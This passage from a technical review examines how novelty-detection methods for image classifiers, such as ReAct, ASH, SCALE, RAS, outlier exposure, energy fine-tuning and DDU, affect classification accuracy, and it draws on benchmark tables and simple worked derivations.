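The cap with the best detection, at the 90th percentile, may not be the best choice. Raising it to the 95th increases FPR95 from 31% to 35% but avoids three-quarters of the accuracy loss. At the 99th percentile, FPR95 is 45%, compared with 58% for the unedited network, and accuracy is 75.12%, marginally higher than without editing. Caps below the 90th percentile worsen both measures. At the 65th, accuracy is 67% and FPR95 is 75%, and at the 10th, accuracy is only 1.22%.

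RAS replaces every activation value, yet its accuracy losses are among the smallest. Guglielmo and Masana measured them on eight combinations of dataset and network.

| Known classes | Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy with RAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 95.06% | 95.03% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 77.25% | 77.26% |
| ImageNet-200 | ResNet-18 | 86.37% | 86.16% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 76.17% | 76.04% |
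| ImageNet | EfficientNet-B0 | 77.80% | 77.73% |
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-T | 82.11% | 82.15% |
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-B | 83.74% | 83.71% |
| ImageNet | ViT-B/16 | 81.14% | 81.14% |

The largest loss in accuracy is 0.21 points, which suggests that the class depends much more on which features are strongest than on how strong they are. An experiment by Djurisic and colleagues also suggests this. They pruned 65% of the activations and set the rest to random values between 0 and 10, and the network still classified 72.16% of ImageNet correctly.

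Editing activations earlier in the network is riskier. When Djurisic and colleagues moved ASH from the penultimate layer towards the input, accuracy fell faster as they pruned more, and detection got worse too.

### Separate passes for the class and the score

Zhang and colleagues list the same accuracy, 76.18%, for ReAct, ASH and the unedited network in the OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark. The benchmark probably takes the class from the unedited network and uses the edited activations only for the novelty score, which would explain the apparent conflict with the losses above. Its evaluator receives an ordinary trained network and the name of a detector as separate inputs, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. If the class does come from the unedited network, the benchmark's accuracy column cannot show how an edit would affect the labels.

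A deployed system can keep its classification accuracy unchanged by running the final layer twice, once on the original activations to get the class and once on the edited activations to get the novelty score. Both *ReAct* and Sun and Li recommend this for any image that the detector accepts. In pytorch-ood, a Python library of detectors, *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.react* makes the separation easy because its edited pass returns only novelty scores, so the developer has to get the class elsewhere.

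The extra computation is one more run of the final layer. For ResNet-50, with 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, that is about two million multiplications, compared with roughly four billion for the whole network. If the edit is in an earlier layer, every later layer has to run twice.

The edits also add little inference time. Guglielmo and Masana timed a batch of images through a ResNet-18 at 18.4 milliseconds with the plain energy score, 18.6 with ReAct, 19.3 with SCALE and 19.5 with RAS. DICE took 27.8, but its mask is the same for every image, so a developer could apply it to the weights once in advance and avoid most of the added time.

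Djurisic and colleagues argue that a detector shouldn't need a cumbersome parallel setup, and they designed ASH to produce both the class and the score in one pass. But when the edit is to the penultimate features, the parallel setup adds only one matrix multiplication, and skipping it lowered ASH-S's accuracy by more than a percentage point at 90% pruning.

A side effect of separate passes is that the score may mostly reflect a class other than the one the system reports. With the cap at 2, image A keeps its original label, class 1, but its energy score of 3.3 comes mainly from the edited logit of class 2. This doesn't matter much for the energy score, which measures overall familiarity, but it would for a score that compares the image with its predicted class.

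### Does pruning help detection, or only scaling?

Because separate passes keep the predicted labels unchanged, the choice between edits depends on how well they detect novelty. Xu and colleagues argue that the pruning in ASH is harmful and that all the benefit comes from scaling.

The theory models activations as a rectified Gaussian, which is a bell curve with its negative values set to zero. It assumes that the curve's mean divided by its standard deviation is higher for known images than for novel ones. Under this assumption, the proof shows that, for some range of percentiles, the largest activations hold a smaller share of the total on known images than on novel ones.

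Suppose the top 15% of activations make up 50% of the total on a known image and 60% on a novel one. Pruning the rest removes 50% of the total from the known image but only 40% from the novel one, which brings their scores closer together. Scaling moves the scores further apart because it multiplies the known image's activations by 7.4 (*r* = 1/0.5 = 2) and the novel image's by only 5.3 (*r* = 1/0.6 = 1.67).

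On ResNet-50, SCALE beat ASH-S on near novelty, with an AUROC of 81.4% against 79.6%. On far novelty the two were almost equal, at 96.5%. Xu and colleagues found that AUROC fell steadily as they pruned more without scaling.

Guglielmo and Masana tested the central assumption on the four main setups of the OpenOOD benchmark and found that it failed in three. Their plots of sorted activations suggest that it held only for ImageNet with ResNet-50, where novel images produce stronger top activations than known ones. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, novel images produce weaker top activations.

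The results only partly fit the theory. SCALE raised AUROC over the plain energy score from 84.0% to 90.4% on ImageNet and lowered it from 90.0% to 85.2% on CIFAR-10, as the theory predicts. But it also raised AUROC on ImageNet-200, from 87.5% to 90.3%, where the theory's assumption fails. Pruning alone helped on ImageNet in two sets of experiments, although the theory predicts that it should hurt. ASH-P reached 85.4% in Guglielmo and Masana's tests, and Djurisic and colleagues measured a rise from 86.2% to 89.0%.

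The theory's weak step is probably its assumption that logits shrink in proportion to the total activation. An activation affects a logit only through its weight, so pruning many small activations with erratic weights could remove more noise than signal. Sun and Li make a similar argument for DICE.

Results from RAS also cast doubt on the original explanation for ReAct, that the cap improves detection by suppressing abnormally high activations. Guglielmo and Masana found that on ImageNet, a version of RAS that only lowers activations added 2.0 points of AUROC, a version that only raises them added 2.2, and full RAS added 2.9. Full RAS brought the average energy scores of known and novel images slightly closer, from 4.9 apart to 4.4. Detection improved because the scores within each group became less spread out, with the standard deviation falling from 4.4 to 3.1 for known images and from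 2.5 to 1.9 for novel ones.

### Networks whose features can be negative

ASH and SCALE were designed for networks like ResNet-50, which set negative activations to zero before the final layer. Many newer networks, including ConvNeXt and vision transformers such as ViT, don't. Guglielmo and Masana tested both kinds of network on ImageNet, and the table gives the AUROC for each method.

| Network | Can features be negative? | Energy score alone | ReAct | ASH-P | ASH-S | SCALE | RAS |
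|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | No | 84% | 87% | 85% | 90% | 90% | 87% |
| ConvNeXt-T | Yes | 69% | 78% | 32% | 33% | 60% | 83% |
| ConvNeXt-B | Yes | 59% | 81% | 17% | 27% | 65% | 85% |
| ViT-B/16 | Yes | 72% | 79% | 22% | 23% | 69% | 81% |

ASH falls far below chance on the three newer networks, so it usually scores a novel image as more familiar than a known one. SCALE does less damage and beats the plain energy score on ConvNeXt-B, but it performs much worse than ReAct and RAS.

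Guglielmo and Masana attribute the problem to the ratio *r*. When no activation is negative, *Q* is at least as large as *Q_p*, so *r* is at least 1 and scaling always amplifies. Negative activations can make *r* negative, in which case SCALE shrinks the features. For example, for features (3, −2, −2), with *Q_p* taken from the largest, *Q* is −1, *r* is −0.33 and the scaling factor is 0.72.

Pruning itself must also be part of the problem, because ASH-P doesn't use *r* and does even worse than ASH-S. ASH removes the lowest values, which in these networks include strongly negative activations that may carry as much information as strongly positive ones.

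Negative features also weaken SCALE's claim about accuracy. The factor is still positive, so scaling doesn't change how the classes rank on the feature part of their logits. But a factor below 1 gives the bias more weight, so the class with the highest feature score can lose to one with a larger bias. If the factor is close to zero, the logits are almost equal to *b*, and the network predicts the class with the largest bias. The unchanged accuracy of 76.18% was measured on ResNet-50, where the factor cannot fall below 1.

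RAS doesn't use the ratio and has no setting to tune. Guglielmo and Masana write that RAS beats every compared method in all but one of their eight setups. This is true for FPR95 but not for AUROC, where ReAct beats it on EfficientNet-B0 and both ASH-S and SCALE beat it on ImageNet-200.

### Newer methods that adapt to each image

AdaSCALE, a 2026 extension of SCALE, chooses the percentile separately for each image. It changes the input slightly and measures how far the activations move, since the largest activations tend to move more on novel images. In Guglielmo and Masana's comparison, it reached an AUROC of 92% on ResNet-50 and 86% on ConvNeXt-B, where it was slightly ahead of RAS, but RAS had the lower FPR95 in six of eight setups. AdaSCALE needs a backward pass through the network for every image, which takes far more computation than an extra run of the final layer. It also has the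 same problem with the bias as SCALE, because it multiplies the activations instead of the finished logits.

*Catalyst* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) applies the factor to the novelty score instead. In networks such as ResNet-50, each penultimate feature is an average over a grid of positions in the image. Catalyst takes the mean, standard deviation or maximum of each feature over that grid. It caps these values, adds them up to get a number *γ*, and multiplies the energy score by *γ*. This does not change the logits, so Catalyst on its own is a scoring method.

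On ImageNet with ResNet-50, the version that uses the mean reduced FPR95 from 57% to 28%, compared with 31% for ReAct and 22% for SCALE, so much of the benefit of editing is available without changing the activations. Hassan and colleagues got their best result, 17%, by combining Catalyst with ReAct, which requires the original logits for the label. Their gains over SCALE were marginal when they used CIFAR-100 as near novelty for a CIFAR-10 network, probably because the two datasets produce such similar features.

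## Why can training for novelty detection lower classification accuracy?

A system that edits activations can still take its label from the unedited ones. After retraining, the original activations are available only if the operator keeps the old network. Most training-time methods, such as outlier exposure, minimise the classification loss plus *λ* times a novelty loss. A training step can lower this sum while raising the classification loss, if *λ* times the novelty loss falls by more than the classification loss rises.

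Novelty detection and accurate classification don't have to conflict. With several well-known methods, a perfect learner with unlimited data would give every known input the same label as it would without training for novelty detection. Any accuracy these methods lose therefore comes from limited data and imperfect learning.

### Outlier exposure and its ideal output

Outlier exposure penalises a classifier when its output on an outlier isn't uniform over the known classes. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) took the outliers for their CIFAR networks from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web. They fine-tuned a trained classifier for ten passes through the training data, with the penalty's weight, *λ*, set to 0.5.

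To find the ideal output, consider a single input *x*. Let *p_in* be how common it is among known inputs, *p_out* how common it is among outliers, and *p(y|x)* the true probability of class *y* if *x* is known. If the network gives class *y* the probability *q(y)*, its expected loss at *x* is

*−p_in · Σ p(y|x) log q(y) − λ · p_out · Σ (1/K) log q(y)*,

where *K* is the number of classes. The two sums combine into one, in which *log q(y)* has the weight *p_in · p(y|x) + λ · p_out/K*. The loss is lowest when each *q(y)* is proportional to its weight, which is also why ordinary training leads towards the true class probabilities. The weights add up to *p_in + λ · p_out*, so the ideal output is

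*q(y) = [p_in · p(y|x) + λ · p_out/K] / [p_in + λ · p_out]*.

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove an equivalent formula.

Suppose a network has ten classes and a blurry picture is 60% likely to be a dog and 30% likely to be a cat. If such pictures are equally common among known images and outliers, and *λ* is 1, the ideal output for dog is (0.6 + 0.1)/2 = 0.35 and for cat (0.3 + 0.1)/2 = 0.20. Dog still has the highest output, because the formula adds the same amount to every class and divides by the same total, but its lead over cat halves from 0.30 to 0.15.

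In general, outlier exposure multiplies the lead by *p_in / (p_in + λ · p_out)*. If no outlier looks like the picture, *p_out* is zero and *λ* has no effect on the lead. The lead shrinks most when *λ* is large and the outliers closely resemble known images. With *λ* at 10, dog would lead by less than 0.03.

A smaller lead matters because a real network only estimates these probabilities. Suppose its estimate is 0.08 too low for dog and 0.08 too high for cat. Without outlier exposure, the network still predicts dog, 0.52 to 0.38, but with outlier exposure it predicts cat, 0.28 to 0.27. This example may overstate the risk, since the errors could shrink along with the lead. The gap between the two logits, which the network computes directly, falls only from 0.69 to 0.56.

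The ranking of the classes stays the same only because the target for outliers is uniform. Hendrycks and colleagues used a uniform target throughout, but they suggest that it could match the class frequencies when some classes are more common than others. Even an ideal learner could then change a label. For example, suppose a picture is 55% likely to be a dog and 45% likely to be a cat, and the training set is 20% dogs and 80% cats. If the picture's class probabilities and the outlier target have equal weight, the ideal output is 0.375 for dog and 0.625 for cat, so the label changes from dog to cat.

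### Background classes and feature length

A uniform output can also be correct for a known input. Bitterwolf and colleagues give the example of a network that identifies which country issued a one-euro coin. One side of the coin is the same in every country, so the correct output for that side is uniform. Outlier exposure trains the network to give the same output for an outlier such as a poker chip, so the output cannot distinguish that side of the coin from the chip.

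A background class solves this problem by giving outliers their own output. For the blurry picture, the ideal outputs are 0.30 for dog, 0.15 for cat and 0.50 for background. The dog output is still higher than the cat output, but the background output is higher than both, so even an ideal learner can mislabel a known image as background. The system can avoid this by taking the label from the largest of the *K* known outputs and using the background output only to detect novelty.

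The background class may also constrain the features. Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, argue that it forces the network to put all outliers in one region of feature space, even if some of them closely resemble a known class. With a linear final layer, that region is convex, so any features between those of two background images are also classified as background. If the outliers include both wolves and cars, the network has to move the features of wolves away from those of dogs and towards those of cars, which may disturb the features it uses for dogs.

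Dhamija and colleagues proposed two losses that need no extra output. Their entropic open-set loss is nearly the same as outlier exposure with *λ* at 1. It trains outliers towards a uniform output, and they can keep features in common with known classes. The Objectosphere loss adds a term that depends on the length of the feature vector *a*:

- *λ · max(ξ − ‖a‖, 0)²* for a known image
- *λ · ‖a‖²* for an outlier

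The constant *ξ* is the minimum feature-vector length for known images. If the final layer has no bias, lengthening a feature vector never changes the predicted class, so an ideal learner could again satisfy both losses. A real network may have difficulty with known images that are faint or partly hidden, because these can look much like outliers, yet the loss lengthens the feature vectors of known images and shortens those of outliers.

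The Objectosphere loss also affects known images. In a network for handwritten digits, it cut the average feature length of novel images from 32 to 2 and that of known digits from 95 to 77. The entropy of the output on known digits, which is zero when the network is certain, rose from 0.015 to 0.056.

A network can become less certain without becoming less accurate. Dhamija and colleagues don't list accuracy separately, but they report the correct classification rate, which can never exceed it. With CIFAR-10 images as the novel inputs and a threshold that accepted 10% of them, the network trained with the entropic loss had a correct classification rate of 98.06%. Its accuracy on digits was therefore at least that high, so the loss cannot have lowered accuracy by more than two points.

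### Energy fine-tuning

Energy fine-tuning trains the energy *E(x)*, which is the negative of the energy score, to be low for known images and high for outliers. Its novelty loss is

*max(0, E(x) − m_in)² + max(0, m_out − E(x′))²*,

where *x* is a known image and *x′* an outlier. The loss is zero when the known image's energy is below *m_in* and the outlier's is above *m_out*.

This loss need not affect classification, because raising every logit by the same amount lowers the energy without changing the class probabilities. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that the ideal network keeps the true class probabilities while its energy varies between *m_in* and *m_out*, depending on how likely the input is to belong to a known class.

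For the blurry picture, the ideal outputs under each objective are:

| Training objective | Dog | Cat | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification only | 0.60 | 0.30 | – |
| Outlier exposure | 0.35 | 0.20 | – |
| Background class | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Energy fine-tuning | 0.60 | 0.30 | – |

Energy fine-tuning conflicts least with classification in theory, yet it lost the most accuracy when Bitterwolf and colleagues compared these methods. It lowered CIFAR-100 accuracy from 77.16% to 73.47%, while outlier exposure reached 77.19% and a background class 77.61%. A method's ideal output is evidently a poor predictor of whether it will lose accuracy in practice.

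However, some of the lost accuracy may come from the fine-tuning schedule, because the energy network was fine-tuned for ten passes while the others were trained from scratch. Fine-tuning a control network for the same ten passes without the energy term would separate the effect of the schedule from that of the energy term.

Changes to the shared layers may also lower accuracy. To raise all the logits together, the features have to move in a direction that ordinary training doesn't reward, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output. Fine-tuning has to produce this movement by changing the earlier layers, which also supply the features for classification. The experiment doesn't test this conjecture.

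### The plant-pathology study

In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) reports a better result for energy fine-tuning on photographs of apple leaves. The network labeled each leaf as healthy or as having one of four diseases. It had about 8,500 training photographs and 1,600 outliers from ImageNet-O, a set of images that ImageNet classifiers tend to mislabel with high confidence. Balanced accuracy is the average of the five per-class accuracies.

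| Method | Balanced accuracy | AUROC with flowers as novel images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, largest softmax probability | 93.4% | 42% |
| Separate yes-or-no output per class | 94.2% | 79% |
| Background class | 94.4% | 99.9% |
| Outlier exposure | 93.6% | 83% |
| Energy fine-tuning | 92.3% | 95% |
| WOODS | 91.6% | 76% |

Shah concludes that energy fine-tuning preserved accuracy, but the table shows that accuracy fell by 1.1 points. Part of the fall could be chance, because with 3,135 test images each figure has a sampling error of about half a point. The fall is small compared with the gain in detection, since the original detector was worse than chance on flowers.

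Outlier exposure and the background class show no loss of classification accuracy. The background network is an imperfect comparison, because Shah trained it from general ImageNet weights, while outlier exposure and energy fine-tuning started from the finished leaf classifier.

WOODS has the lowest accuracy, and its training goals conflict most directly. It learns from unlabelled images like those a deployed system collects, which mix known and novel inputs. Its objective pushes the whole mixture towards "novel" while limiting the classification loss and false alarms on known images. About half of Shah's mixture was apple leaves, so the objective pushed some leaves towards "novel" while the limits held others at "known".

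### Rescaled logits and reciprocal points

LogitNorm, which needs no outliers, replaces the logits *z* in the training loss with

*z / (τ‖z‖)*,

where *‖z‖* is the length of the logit vector and *τ* is a constant. According to *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (2022), a network that already labels a training image correctly can keep lowering its loss by making the logits longer. LogitNorm removes this incentive.

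Normalising the logits preserves their order, so it does not change the predicted label. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) proposes a similar normalisation for trained networks, where it changes only the confidence. If a LogitNorm network is less accurate, the cause must be the weights it learned.

The constraint on those weights can be mild. Adding the same number to every logit changes the vector's length but not the probabilities, so the network can still express any probabilities that aren't too extreme. With three classes, the highest possible probability is 63% when *τ* is 1 and more than 99.99% when *τ* is 0.1. When this maximum is low, an image that the network already classifies correctly keeps changing the weights until its logits point in exactly the best direction. This could reduce the influence of images that the network still gets wrong, or it could help by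 reducing overfitting.

Generalized ODIN also rescales the logits, but it learns the factor. It computes each logit as *h_y(x)/g(x)*, where *g(x)* is a positive number that all classes share, so *g* cannot change which class wins. It does affect training, because the gradient that reaches *h_y* is

*(q(y) − t(y)) / g(x)*,

where *t(y)* is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. For the same output probabilities, an image with *g* at 0.9 sends back a third of the gradient of an image with *g* at 0.3. If the network learns a large *g* for difficult known images, it may learn less from the very images that it needs to correct.

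Adversarial reciprocal point learning (ARPL) replaces the usual logits with distances. Each class has a reciprocal point, which represents everything outside that class, and the network chooses the class whose reciprocal point is farthest from the image's features. A second loss limits these distances to keep the features of known classes out of the space where novel ones might fall. For a dog image, the classification loss pushes the features away from the "not a dog" point while the second loss limits how far they can go, so two similar classes may not have enough room to separate. LogitNorm preserves the predicted label because it scales all of an image's logits by the same factor, but ARPL's limit doesn't scale the distances this way and so doesn't have the same guarantee.

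### Auxiliary tasks

Another approach adds a task that makes the network keep information that classification would discard. In rotation prediction, the network receives images turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and a second output predicts the angle. If this output does badly on a test image, the image is probably novel. The task may improve classification, because finding the top of a dog requires recognising its head and legs. But it also makes the features depend on orientation, while a classifier should usually give a dog the same label whichever way up it is.

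CSI combines rotation prediction with contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar features to two altered copies of the same image and different features to different images. Bitterwolf and colleagues describe CSI as treating strongly altered copies, such as rotated ones, as different images. Its version for labelled data makes the features of two dog images more similar if they have the same rotation and less similar if they have different rotations. This conflicts with classification when ignoring rotation would help the classifier.

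CROSR, which Yoshihashi, Shao and colleagues present in *Classification-Reconstruction Learning for Open-Set Recognition*, trains the network to reconstruct its input as well as classify it. Reconstruction needs details such as the background and lighting, which are mostly irrelevant to the class. Reconstruction also works best for detection when the network compresses the image into a short code, whereas a classifier for many classes needs wide layers. CROSR therefore puts the compression on side branches and leaves the main path at full width.

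They state that CROSR doesn't harm classification of known inputs, and their measurements mostly support this:

| Known classes | Network | Classification only | With reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Plain convolutional | 99.1% | 99.2% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | Plain convolutional | 94.3% | 94.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Plain convolutional | 93.4% | 93.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet | 94.4% | 94.0% |

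On CIFAR-10, both networks misclassified about 40 more images out of 10,000. This could be chance, although the drop was the same for both. These figures exclude CROSR's final step, an extended version of OpenMax that can change labels, so the complete system may be slightly less accurate.

### What causes the losses in practice?

Real training can fall short of the ideal because the data are finite, the network has limited capacity, classification and novelty detection share features, or the optimisation goes wrong. The evidence is stronger for some of these causes than for others.

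If the two losses competed strongly, raising *λ* should lower accuracy. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained outlier-exposure networks at five values of *λ*, with outliers from OpenImages, a large public photo collection. The last column shows FPR95 averaged over six sets of novel images.

| *λ* | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.36% | 77.28% | 52% |
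| 0.25 | 95.31% | 76.96% | 46% |
| 0.5 | 95.27% | 77.22% | 36% |
| 1 | 95.06% | 77.19% | 35% |
| 2 | 95.19% | 76.95% | 33% |

Sampling error is about 0.2 points for CIFAR-10 and 0.4 for CIFAR-100, so the differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance. On CIFAR-100, increasing *λ* twentyfold greatly improved detection and barely lowered accuracy.

A different sweep did lower accuracy. In *Improved Robustness to Open Set Inputs via Tempered Mixup*, Roady, Hayes and Kanan (2020) made their own outliers by blending pairs of known images. The more even the blend, the closer its target is to uniform. With ten classes, a blend of 75% dog and 25% cat has a target of 0.425 for dog and 0.175 for cat, and an even blend has 0.1 for every class. As they increased the weight of the uniform part of the target, the combined measure of classification and rejection improved at first, then fell because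 the network could no longer classify known images accurately.

The ideal-output formula may explain the difference. Blends of known images lie much closer to the known classes than most web photographs, so *p_out* is higher near known images and the winning class loses more of its lead. If this is right, developers face a trade-off, because outliers close to the known classes are often the most useful for detection. Dhamija and colleagues found that training a digit network with letters as outliers helped it reject photographs, but training with photographs didn't help it reject letters.

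Published accuracy losses may also look small because of how researchers choose *λ*. Hendrycks and colleagues chose values that had a negligible effect on accuracy, so their results cannot show what happens to accuracy when a developer prioritizes detection.

Sharing features seems to do little harm by itself. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested this by adding one output to a classifier to tell known images from outliers. The two losses applied to separate outputs, so they could affect each other only through the shared layers. Classification accuracy rose slightly, from 95.16% to 95.28% on CIFAR-10 and from 77.16% to 77.35% on CIFAR-100. When the known images came from part of ImageNet and the outliers from the rest, accuracy rose from 96.34% to 97.59%, perhaps because related outliers help the network learn better features. Accuracy barely changed when the outliers were house numbers, which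 have little in common with the CIFAR classes.

Accuracy can fall much further when labelled data are scarce. In another experiment, Bitterwolf and colleagues kept the labels for only 5,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Outlier exposure, which used only the labelled images as known, reached 72.53% accuracy with outliers from OpenImages and 41.18% with outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a difference of 31 points from the choice of outliers alone. The experiment did not include an ordinarily trained network, so the total loss is unclear.

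The network may have memorised the 5,000 labelled images and treated everything else as an outlier, including new pictures of dogs. This would be more likely with Tiny Images, which closely resembles CIFAR because it originally included the CIFAR pictures, though Bitterwolf and colleagues removed them. The network with the extra output also learned from the 45,000 unlabelled images, as examples of known inputs, and it reached 86.65% and 82.74% with the same two outlier sets. These results fit this explanation, but the extra images may instead have helped the network learn better features.

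Optimisation problems are the best-documented cause of large drops in accuracy. Shah found that a large *λ* and a high learning rate made outlier exposure collapse, and the network gave nearly uniform outputs even for apple leaves. In WOODS, an automatically adjusted penalty grew past 20 and the novelty loss dominated training, which cut validation accuracy by 20%. Shah fixed this by slowing the adjustment, allowing more false alarms and capping the penalty at 5.

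The training schedule also affects accuracy. In experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 network had an error rate of 5.16% after ordinary training, 5.27% after fine-tuning with outliers, and 4.26% when trained with outliers from the start. Shah couldn't get training from the start to converge on about 10,000 images and had to fine-tune an already trained classifier at a low learning rate, with a warm-up period for classification.

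Shah inferred from these failed runs that the two objectives compete from the first pass through the data, but too high a learning rate could also cause such failures. Comparing the gradients of the two losses on the shared weights would test for this conflict more directly. If the gradients point in opposing directions, a small step that lowers one loss raises the other. The role of capacity is even more speculative. Testing it would require repeating the training on networks of several sizes to see whether larger ones lose less accuracy.

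## What happens to accuracy when the latent space or the layers are constrained?

A classifier becomes accurate partly by learning to ignore differences that don't affect the label, such as the lighting, background and coat in two photographs of dogs. A novelty detector may need those differences, because an unusual coat might be the only sign that an animal isn't a dog. Some methods therefore limit what a network's features can discard, and others prescribe where each class lies in the latent space.

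van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, illustrate the tension with inputs that have two measurements, *x₁* and *x₂*, both usually within a few units of zero. Apart from occasional noise, the label depends only on the sign of *x₁*, so the best classifier ignores *x₂*. It then treats the input (1, 1000) exactly like (1, 0), although it never saw anything like the former in training. Whether a detector should reject that input depends on what *x₂* measures. If it is a blood test, 1,000 is alarming. If it is the temperature on a distant planet, it is irrelevant to the patient, and the training labels can't distinguish the two cases. Forcing the network to represent *x₂* can also make accurate classification harder.

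### Feature collapse and neural collapse

Feature collapse happens when a network gives a novel input nearly the same features as a known one. Neural collapse concerns only the known classes. Each class's features shrink to a single point, and the network predicts the class whose point is nearest to the input's features. These points form a simplex around the overall mean, which is an equilateral triangle when there are three classes.

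A network can have one kind of collapse without the other. For example, suppose every dog has *x₁* = 1, every cat has *x₁* = −1, and *x₂* lies between −1 and 1 for both. A novel input has *x₁* = 1 and *x₂* = 10.

| Features the network computes | Dogs | Novel input | Neural collapse? | Feature collapse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x₁* and *x₂* | (1, −1) to (1, 1) | (1, 10) | No | No |
| *x₁* and 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | Yes | Yes |
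| *x₁* and the distance of *x₂* outside the range −1 to 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 9) | Yes | No |

All three networks classify dogs and cats perfectly. The third is best for detection, because the dogs don't vary at all and the novel input is far away. But ordinary training gives no reason to prefer it to the second, since no training input has *x₂* outside the usual range.

### Networks that preserve distances

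One way to prevent feature collapse is to require that the distance between any two inputs roughly carries over to their features. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, write this bi-Lipschitz condition as

*K_L · ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K_U · ‖x − x′‖*,

where *f* computes the features. The lower limit keeps different inputs apart, and the upper limit stops small changes in the input from having large effects. A strict lower limit also rules out neural collapse, including the harmless kind in the third row of the table, because all dogs would have to keep some distance from one another.

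Residual networks offer a convenient way to impose both limits. A residual block computes *h(x) = x + g(x)*. Suppose *g* has Lipschitz constant *c*, which means that *‖g(x) − g(x′)‖* is never more than *c‖x − x′‖*. The difference between two outputs is

*h(x) − h(x′) = (x − x′) + (g(x) − g(x′))*.

The second part is at most *c* times as long as the first, so the distance is multiplied by at most 1 + *c* if the two parts point the same way, and by at least 1 − *c* if they point in opposite ways. The lower limit exists only while *c* is below 1. The factors multiply from block to block, so with *c* = 0.5 and four blocks the distance changes by a factor between 0.5⁴ = 0.0625 and 1.5⁴ = 5.06. Spectral normalisation keeps *c* low by scaling down any weight matrix in *g* that stretches its input too much.

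With these four blocks, two photographs of dogs that start 16 units apart must stay at least 1 unit apart, so the network can't erase their backgrounds completely. Two photographs that start 0.1 units apart can end up no more than 0.51 apart, which limits how far the network can magnify a tiny detail that separates two breeds. The blocks can't fold the input space either. If one class fills a disc in the plane and another fills a ring around it, the ring still surrounds the disc after every block, and no straight line can separate them. (The difficulty disappears if the network first adds a third dimension, because a block can then lift the ring above the disc.)

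These constraints don't necessarily reduce accuracy. The final layer can give zero weight to features that are irrelevant to the label, so a network can preserve information about a photograph's background without letting it affect the classification.

The limits are also loose in practice. A Wide-ResNet-28-10, a common network for small images, has 12 residual blocks, so even with *c* at 0.5, two images could end up about 4,000 times closer together than they started. The network also reduces the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR image to 640 features, and any continuous function that does this must give some different inputs identical features. *probly* (2026), which describes a software library for estimating uncertainty, calls such features only "approximately bi-Lipschitz".

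*Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) objects that small Lipschitz constants worsen feature collapse because they concentrate a network's outputs around their mean. But dividing every feature by ten would also divide the upper Lipschitz constant by ten without changing any relative distance, so concentration alone doesn't make novel inputs harder to detect.

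### How accurate are DUQ, SNGP and DDU?

DUQ, the method of van Amersfoort and colleagues, replaces the softmax layer with distances. For each class, a matrix *W_c* transforms the features, and the network compares the result with a class centre *e_c*:

*K_c = exp(−‖W_c f(x) − e_c‖² / (2nσ²))*,

where *n* is the length of *e_c* and *σ* is a constant. The largest *K_c* determines the class and also serves as the novelty score. To discourage feature collapse, training adds the gradient penalty

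*λ · (‖∇ₓ Σ_c K_c‖² − 1)²*,

which keeps the sum of the *K_c* changing at a steady rate as the input changes. In a two-dimensional test, a penalty that only capped this rate gave much worse results, since a function that ignores its input completely also satisfies a cap. But the full penalty doesn't guarantee distance preservation. A network could satisfy it by responding to *x₁* and still ignore *x₂*. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge this gap and call their explanation of why the penalty works speculative.

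SNGP uses spectral normalisation instead of the penalty and replaces the softmax layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty should grow with distance from the training data. DDU, proposed by Mukhoti and colleagues, also uses spectral normalisation but keeps the ordinary softmax layer. After training, it fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class and rejects inputs whose features have low density under these distributions. DDU is therefore a scoring method applied to a constrained network.

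Mukhoti and colleagues compared all three on a Wide-ResNet-28-10, averaging over 25 runs. The novel images came from Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs. For the ordinary network, the score was the entropy of its softmax output.

| Known classes | Network | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 95.98% | 88.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | DUQ | 94.6% | 86.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | SNGP | 96.04% | 90.0% |
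| CIFAR-10 | DDU | 95.97% | 91.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 80.26% | 81.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | SNGP | 80.00% | 78.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | DDU | 80.98% | 83.1% |

Spectral normalisation barely reduces accuracy here. DDU's accuracy is 0.01 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 0.72 points higher on CIFAR-100. DDU also makes small changes to the network's layers, which may account for some of the gain.

DUQ loses 1.4 points, but it also changes the output layer and the classification loss, so the gradient penalty may not be the cause. Van Amersfoort and colleagues report that DUQ matches the accuracy of softmax networks. However, DUQ is harder to train. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ with a ResNet-50 failed to reach reasonable quality on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and attributes the failure to the gradient penalty. DUQ did train after the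 researchers switched to spectral normalisation and chose the settings carefully. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) also drops the penalty and instead uses a network that is bi-Lipschitz by construction.

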